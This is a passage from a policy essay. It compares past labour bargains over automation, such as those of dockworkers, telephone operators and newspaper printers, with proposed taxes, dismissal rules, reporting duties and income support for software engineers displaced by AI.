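Bargaining was far more hostile on the East and Gulf coasts. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, found that every contract renewal over ten years had led to a strike and a court order suspending it. The East Coast union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours because of containers.

Employers financed the New York guarantee with a charge on containers, and Levinson reports that longshoremen there were still receiving payments in 2005. A longshoreman who was 25 in 1965 would have turned 65 that year, so a guarantee with no end date can last for a whole career. The charge meant that money for displaced workers came from the use of the technology that displaced them, and it raised more as container traffic grew. The Pacific fund of 1960 cost a fixed amount and ended after five and a half years, but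 it left longshoremen without an income guarantee when the largest job losses came.

### What happened to telephone operators

In the telephone industry, managers set the pace of automation. Until the late 1910s, nearly every US caller had to ask an operator, usually a young woman, to connect the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the system, then began installing equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves. Its regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last were converted in 1978.

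*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied the effects of the switch to dial telephones in 2,846 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Each one usually switched all at once, so the researchers could compare it with similar places that still had operators. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up about 2 percent of employment for women of that age. Because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a possible first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in some birth years.

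The women who already worked as operators suffered most. Feigenbaum and Gross linked the records of more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had compiled. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

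Operators in towns that had switched were less likely to be working at all ten years later, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially older women, had stopped working.

Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, while others took lower-paid work such as serving food. The limited wage data showed no significant fall in pay. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed such workers. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new work for young women once they became easier to hire. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression, when there was less demand for them.

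High turnover did not protect the women who wanted to stay. AT&T documents mention turnover of up to 40 percent a year, at which rate only 22 percent of a group of operators would still be there after three years. Preparing an exchange for dialling took two to three years, but customers needed operators until the moment of the switch, so the company could reduce its permanent staff through turnover only if it hired temporary workers to fill the gaps. Employers can introduce coding agents gradually, which makes it easier to reduce staff through turnover.

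The good outcome for later generations may not carry over to software. A young woman who could no longer become a telephone operator could learn to type fairly quickly, and the number of office jobs was growing. A computer science degree takes years to earn, and AI is also changing many of the jobs that graduates could take instead.

### Printers who bargained twice

New York's newspaper printers had more control over their work than the longshoremen. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, included the foremen who supervised them, and newspapers rarely introduced new typesetting equipment without its consent. In December 1962, after talks on pay, benefits and automation failed, the printers went on strike and helped shut down the city's main daily papers.

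When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the printers' union demanded half of the savings in wages. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said the paper could not afford this and gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The New York Times promised the printers that their jobs would disappear only as people quit or retired. Reporters and other staff belonged to a different union, the Newspaper Guild, which feared that the printers would take any new jobs connected with the machines. TIME's *Another Blackout in New York* describes the Guild's demand for equal treatment.

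New York's newspaper printers lost most of their bargaining power in May 1974, when they went on strike at the Daily News and found that it could print two million papers a day without them. Two months later, their union agreed to let the Times, the Daily News and other papers automate typesetting. In exchange, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

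Bertram Powers, the union's president, won a lifetime employment guarantee for hundreds of printers at the Times. On 2 July 1978 the paper produced its last issue on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from molten metal.

The contract guaranteed jobs only for existing printers. It did not save the trade, because publishers had no reason to train new ones. It also shows that a union can still get good terms after losing most of its power to stop production. One reason may be that the guarantee cost publishers less each year as printers retired, while the savings from automation continued. Publishers also avoided another long strike. The sources give no figure for how much they saved.

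### Factory workers in Germany and the Netherlands

More recent studies reach different conclusions about whether automation mainly harms established workers or newcomers. A 2018 study by Dauth and colleagues, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that German manufacturing workers whose industries adopted many robots were no more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to different work at the same company. Manufacturing employment fell because fewer young people got jobs there, although growth in service jobs made up for the loss.

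In a 2019 study, Bessen and colleagues looked at Dutch firms that suddenly spent much more on automation of any kind. Their existing employees became more likely to leave and lost income over the next five years. Benefits replaced only part of the loss, and older employees lost more than younger ones.

Labour law alone can't easily explain the difference, because both countries require larger firms to let employees elect works councils, which management must consult on major changes. The studies also measured different things, since the German one followed industries that used robots and the Dutch one followed individual firms across most of the private economy. But the German results show that an industry can avoid layoffs and still place the burden on young people, as US software employers seem to be doing by hiring fewer juniors.

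### What made the bargains possible

The negotiated cases had several conditions in common. Software engineering in the United States lacks most of them.

| Condition | Pacific docks | New York newspapers | US software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union strong enough to stop production | Yes | Yes, until 1974 | No, few engineers belong to one |
| Few employers, or one body that speaks for them | One association for the whole coast | A small group of daily papers | No, thousands of firms in many industries |
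| Work tied to one place | Yes | Largely | No, firms can hire engineers abroad |
| Large savings to share | Yes | Apparently | Possibly, but hard to measure |
| A clear list of people to protect | Fully registered workers | 1,785 employees and substitutes | No |

Employers paid the Pacific longshoremen because their union could both threaten a strike and promise that its members would keep working under the new rules. A group of engineers at one company could not make such a promise on behalf of the profession.

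The employers' association collected contributions from its members according to the cargo they handled, so no large firm could avoid its share. If one shipping line had paid into a fund on its own, its rivals could have used the same machines at lower cost. Elevator operators in New York lacked this advantage because they worked for many separate building owners. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them, but the number of operators still fell from more than 24,000 in 1950 to about 11,000 in 1970, according to Freeman.

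Freeman also describes a case in which the employer could leave. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company announced that it would move its Brooklyn factory, with 1,400 workers, to Virginia, where wages were about half those in Brooklyn. The union won a verbal promise of severance and early retirement pay. It kept campaigning against the move, and 600 workers then occupied the factory to get the promise in writing. The company withdrew the offer and left. Only 18 production workers transferred, and six months after the closure 74 percent of the union members who answered a survey were still unemployed. Shipping companies could not move the ports, but a software company can open an office in another country much more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory.

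Large savings let employers compensate longshoremen and still be better off. The savings also had to be easy to measure. A port could count tons per hour, and a newspaper knew how many typesetters a machine replaced. Software firms may save a great deal with AI, but they have no equally good measure of output, so engineers and employers would struggle to agree on how much there was to share.

In 1961, New York's transit workers threatened to strike over a test of a crewless subway train. They won a driver on board during the trial and a two-year promise of no layoffs. The transit authority later abandoned the automatic train because it saved too little money.

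These conditions come from a handful of cases, and growing trade helped the longshoremen at least as much as their contract did. Even where every condition held, the agreements mostly protected existing workers. New York's transit authority had already cut its staff from 42,068 to 34,360 between 1955 and 1960 by not replacing people who left. The union tacitly accepted this, although it closed off thousands of openings. Staff fell by about 4 percent a year, close to the rate at which US software developers leave their occupation.

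In 1962, New York's construction electricians struck for just over a week and won a basic working week of 25 hours, though with regular overtime they still worked at least 30. Their leader, Harry Van Arsdale, wanted shorter hours partly as an answer to automation. To help pay for the change, the union let employers use more apprentices, who earned less than qualified electricians. It took on 1,020 that year, including more than 200 Black and Puerto Rican trainees in a trade that had largely excluded them. The official who monitored the contract found that it had created jobs, but fewer than expected.

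## Policies proposed for managing the change in software

Few software engineers can bargain over AI as the longshoremen bargained over machines. One exception is about 300 quality-assurance testers at ZeniMax, Microsoft's video-game subsidiary, whose union won its first contract in 2025. The union's agreement with the company on AI requires the company to tell the union when AI may affect members' work and to negotiate if the union asks. This gives current testers a say in how their jobs change but doesn't help people who hope to be hired as testers.

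Most other proposals rely on governments to influence how quickly AI replaces workers, what information employers publish, how many jobs are open to beginners, or how much income people have after losing work. In late 2026, the main national measures in the United States were still bills, though three states had passed reporting rules. China had court rulings and national guidelines.

### Taxes on AI use

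Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that US lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. A tax meant to slow the replacement of workers has to be large enough to change employers' decisions, while a tax meant to raise money can be small. The bills in Congress would mostly raise money, but the economist Simon Johnson wants to slow replacement. He called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", according to the Cato Institute (2026).

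Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced one of these bills in the summer of 2026. It would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or their revenue from AI services, whichever tax raises more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue, and would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would fund new jobs in areas such as house-building and child care.

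Such a tax would hardly respond to job losses in software alone. Developers make up about 1.7 million of roughly 160 million US workers, so if one in ten lost their job and found no other, national unemployment would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

The starting rates are also too low to affect hiring much. In the earlier training example, where AI did a junior's $90,000 of routine work for $10,000, the tax would have to be 800 percent for the AI to cost as much as the junior. US employers already pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages and nothing comparable on the AI they buy, so the proposed rates would still tax AI less than wages.

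Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits" to finance a fund for workers. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time. The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), but it had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

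Kelly's bill shows how hard it is to choose a unit to tax. It prices "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, which the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) calls an odd choice. Ten kilobytes hold about 250 lines of code, while a short video might take up 100 megabytes. If the charge depends on the size of what the AI generates, a company that makes one such video would pay as much as a company whose agents write 2.5 million lines of code.

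Neither bill tries to identify automated tasks. Both would tax an engineer who asks an assistant to explain old code in the same way as a company that uses an agent to replace a tester. This makes the taxes easier to collect, but they would discourage uses of AI that complement people's work. To tax only replacement, officials would have to decide who would have done each task without AI, which employers themselves rarely know. International negotiators would face the same difficulty. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reports that Rebecca Burch, a US Treasury official, said talks on taxing the digital economy would never finish if they included AI, because the problem would be too hard to define.

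Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would drive investment abroad and do little to protect workers. Governments could reduce the loss of investment by taxing AI where the customer is, as they do with many sales taxes, so that moving a data centre abroad would not lower the tax. But a foreign software company could still use untaxed AI and export the finished program, and a domestic one could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. These ways around the tax matter little at a rate of 2 percent but would matter much more at a rate high enough to save junior jobs.

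Senator Mark Warner would instead remove a tax break. His Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July, would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for AI data centres. According to the Tax Foundation, a US research group, the bill would apply to a data centre that uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. The group defends immediate deductions because they encourage investment, which raises productivity and pay in the long run. Beraja and Zorzi's suggestion that governments start by cutting subsidies for automation supports Warner's approach. But the bill is a blunt way to protect engineers, since the same data centres also serve hospitals and laboratories.

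Some AI companies accept the idea of new taxes. OpenAI suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or explore taxes on automated labour, to pay for social programmes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that AI could cause extreme inequality and that governments need to respond. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would pay a 10 percent token tax. But general support commits OpenAI and Anthropic to very little, and neither answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the taxes before Congress.

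### Limits on dismissal

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to dismiss someone because AI can do the job. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, who checked the output of language models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and ended his contract when he refused it. Chinese law allows such a dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. An appeal court in Hangzhou held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change and that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable. Pak's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that a Beijing arbitration panel had earlier reached a similar decision about a map-data worker, treating the switch to AI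 as a business choice.

The rulings don't ban employers from replacing workers with AI. A court in Guangzhou also ruled for a dismissed graphic designer. According to its judge, Chen Shiyuan, who spoke to China National Radio's website (央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026)), AI could justify a dismissal if its effect on that job were unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's reasonable control, but the employer would first have to negotiate a change to the contract. The designer's company had no proof that it had discussed anything except severance.

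A company that can replace a whole job with AI may be able to afford the penalty. The Guangzhou court ordered the employer to pay 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). The extra sum was roughly four months' pay. In Zhou's case, Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* puts the award at 260,000 yuan, a little over ten months of his old salary. If AI is cheap, an employer could recover either amount from saved wages within about a year. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the valid economic grounds for dismissal, according to the same article.

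Enforcement is another weakness. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Layoffs have continued. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs, though it isn't clear that AI was the reason for all of these cuts. A dismissal rule also can't help people who have never had a job, and nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June.

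In October China's State Council issued guidelines telling officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving high-impact AI projects, according to Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that officials are also to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI use in labour-intensive industries and to favour its use where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. The government encourages companies to give staff advance notice of large deployments. But an approval process suits a new automated factory better than a software company, which can subscribe to coding agents in an afternoon. The guidelines also promote AI as a source of new jobs and occupations, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026),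 so they are meant to encourage its adoption as well as restrain it.

### Duties to report job cuts

Reporting rules have the broadest political support in the United States. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs connected to AI, and the department would publish the totals. A bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026, and both bills were still before Congress in early December, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

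Another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor" and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts of automation. It would also provide for a study of a programme to retrain displaced workers quickly. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Jim Banks, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, was still pressing for better data in July.

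States have moved faster. Connecticut's law took effect in October and requires employers' layoff notices to address AI's role in the layoffs. In September, California's governor signed SB 951, which the state's union federation supported. From July 2027, California employers must give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and the state must publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring.

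Few employers have admitted to AI layoffs on New York's form, which shows how easily such a rule can fail. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Layoff reports also miss the junior jobs that employers leave unfilled. Jacobs says the House bill would produce data on hiring too, but a company can't easily list the people it would have hired.

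A better rule would require employers to report each worker's occupation and start date, rather than explain their staffing decisions. US states already collect every worker's pay each quarter to run unemployment insurance, but most don't record occupations. Adding occupations and start dates to these records would let researchers see when junior hiring falls at particular firms. They would still need to estimate what hiring would have been without AI to tell how much of the fall was due to it.

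### Paying for beginners

Several proposals would pay for training, but few would pay companies to take on junior engineers. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, has called for a tax on commercial AI use to fund apprenticeships. Kelly's bill would offer grants for paid routes into work that relies on human judgement, physical presence and relationships, so it would mostly lead young people away from coding.

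Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a tax credit for companies that train workers in AI skills. It would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. In the training example, a junior engineer costs the employer $80,000 more a year than using AI for the same work, so the credit would cover about 3 percent of that difference. Companies could also claim it for senior engineers, whom they would keep anyway.

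A levy could raise more and deal with poaching, because companies that train nobody would have to contribute. Since 2017 UK employers have paid a levy of 0.5 percent of their payroll above £3 million, which they can spend on approved apprenticeships. The results are discouraging. Apprenticeship starts in England fell 24 percent, from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to 376,000 in 2017–18, the levy's first full year. The government changed other rules at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. But employers also moved money towards advanced courses, often for existing staff. From January 2026 the government largely restricted funding for master's-level apprenticeships to people aged 16 to 21.

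The UK rate would also be too low for software if AI did most junior work cheaply. A 0.5 percent levy on a company with 500 staff and a payroll of $100 million would raise $500,000, enough to cover the $80,000 gap for six juniors. Supporting 25 juniors, or 5 percent of its staff, would require a 2 percent levy. This example assumes that AI can do everything a beginner does, so the real gap is probably smaller at many companies today.

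A hiring subsidy also pays for people whom companies would have hired without it. If a subsidy of $10,000 per junior engineer leads a company to hire eleven instead of ten, the government spends $110,000 for one extra job. The government could pay only for hires above the previous year's number, though this would reward companies that had just cut hiring. Companies could also ask juniors to stay for several years or repay the cost of their training. That would protect the employer's investment, but it would make it harder for juniors to leave for better pay.

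### Income for people who lose work

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous pay for 26 weeks. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced on 23 October, would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Kelly's bill would help laid-off engineers straight away, but a slump confined to software would be too small to trigger Wyden's longer payments. Graduates who have never worked usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

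Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. The US tried it for workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to trade, paying half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and that the programme probably paid for itself. The programme excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000, so this is weak evidence of how wage insurance would affect engineers. An engineer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would lose $80,000 over two years, and the maximum payment of $10,000 would replace an eighth of that.

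Retraining has a mixed record, but a better one than its reputation suggests. In a 2018 study, Hyman examined applications for trade-related retraining. Some officials approved more applications than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications failed, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. Retraining may work less well for engineers if AI is also changing the office jobs they retrain for.

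Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two other ways to share the gains. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of large AI companies, to be held in a public fund that pays dividends. Because the tax would not recur, it would not make automating further tasks more expensive, so it would not slow replacement. Sanders also supports a 32-hour week without loss of pay. If a team of 40 engineers each worked a fifth fewer hours, their employer would need 50 engineers to cover the same hours. But if AI had raised output per hour by 25 percent, the original 40 could do the same work in the shorter week, so they would share the gain but no jobs would be created. US overtime law exempts most salaried software engineers, so shortening the legal working week would not necessarily shorten theirs.

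### The case against special measures

In Bloomberg Tax's *Directors Say Talks to Tax Artificial Intelligence Are Premature* (2026), Daniel Goff, Microsoft's head of tax, argues that governments have never had special taxes on efficiency and did not tax tractors or bulldozers for raising productivity. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has written one against taxes that single out AI, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*. The Tax Foundation argues that AI's economic effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to design taxes around them.

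Goff's point about precedent doesn't show that workers displaced by earlier machines did well, and many telephone operators did not. Uncertainty is a better argument, especially against high taxes that would be costly if job losses turned out to be small, but it is a weak argument against collecting better data, which costs little and would reduce the uncertainty. One can also oppose a tax and still support helping displaced workers. Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that many jobs will disappear and objects only to holding the change back.

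Narayanan and Kapoor believe that liability law and industry regulation already slow AI's effects, and that governments could strengthen these rules. They consider this more reliable than trying to slow the technology. A bank that must compensate customers for a faulty payment has good reason to have an engineer check an agent's code. But their essay also describes software engineering as having very few regulatory barriers, so these rules probably protect engineers less than they protect doctors or lawyers. Stricter liability would also favour experienced engineers, because a company worried about lawsuits will want someone with good judgement to approve each change. It could slow the replacement of engineers and still leave beginners unable to enter the profession.
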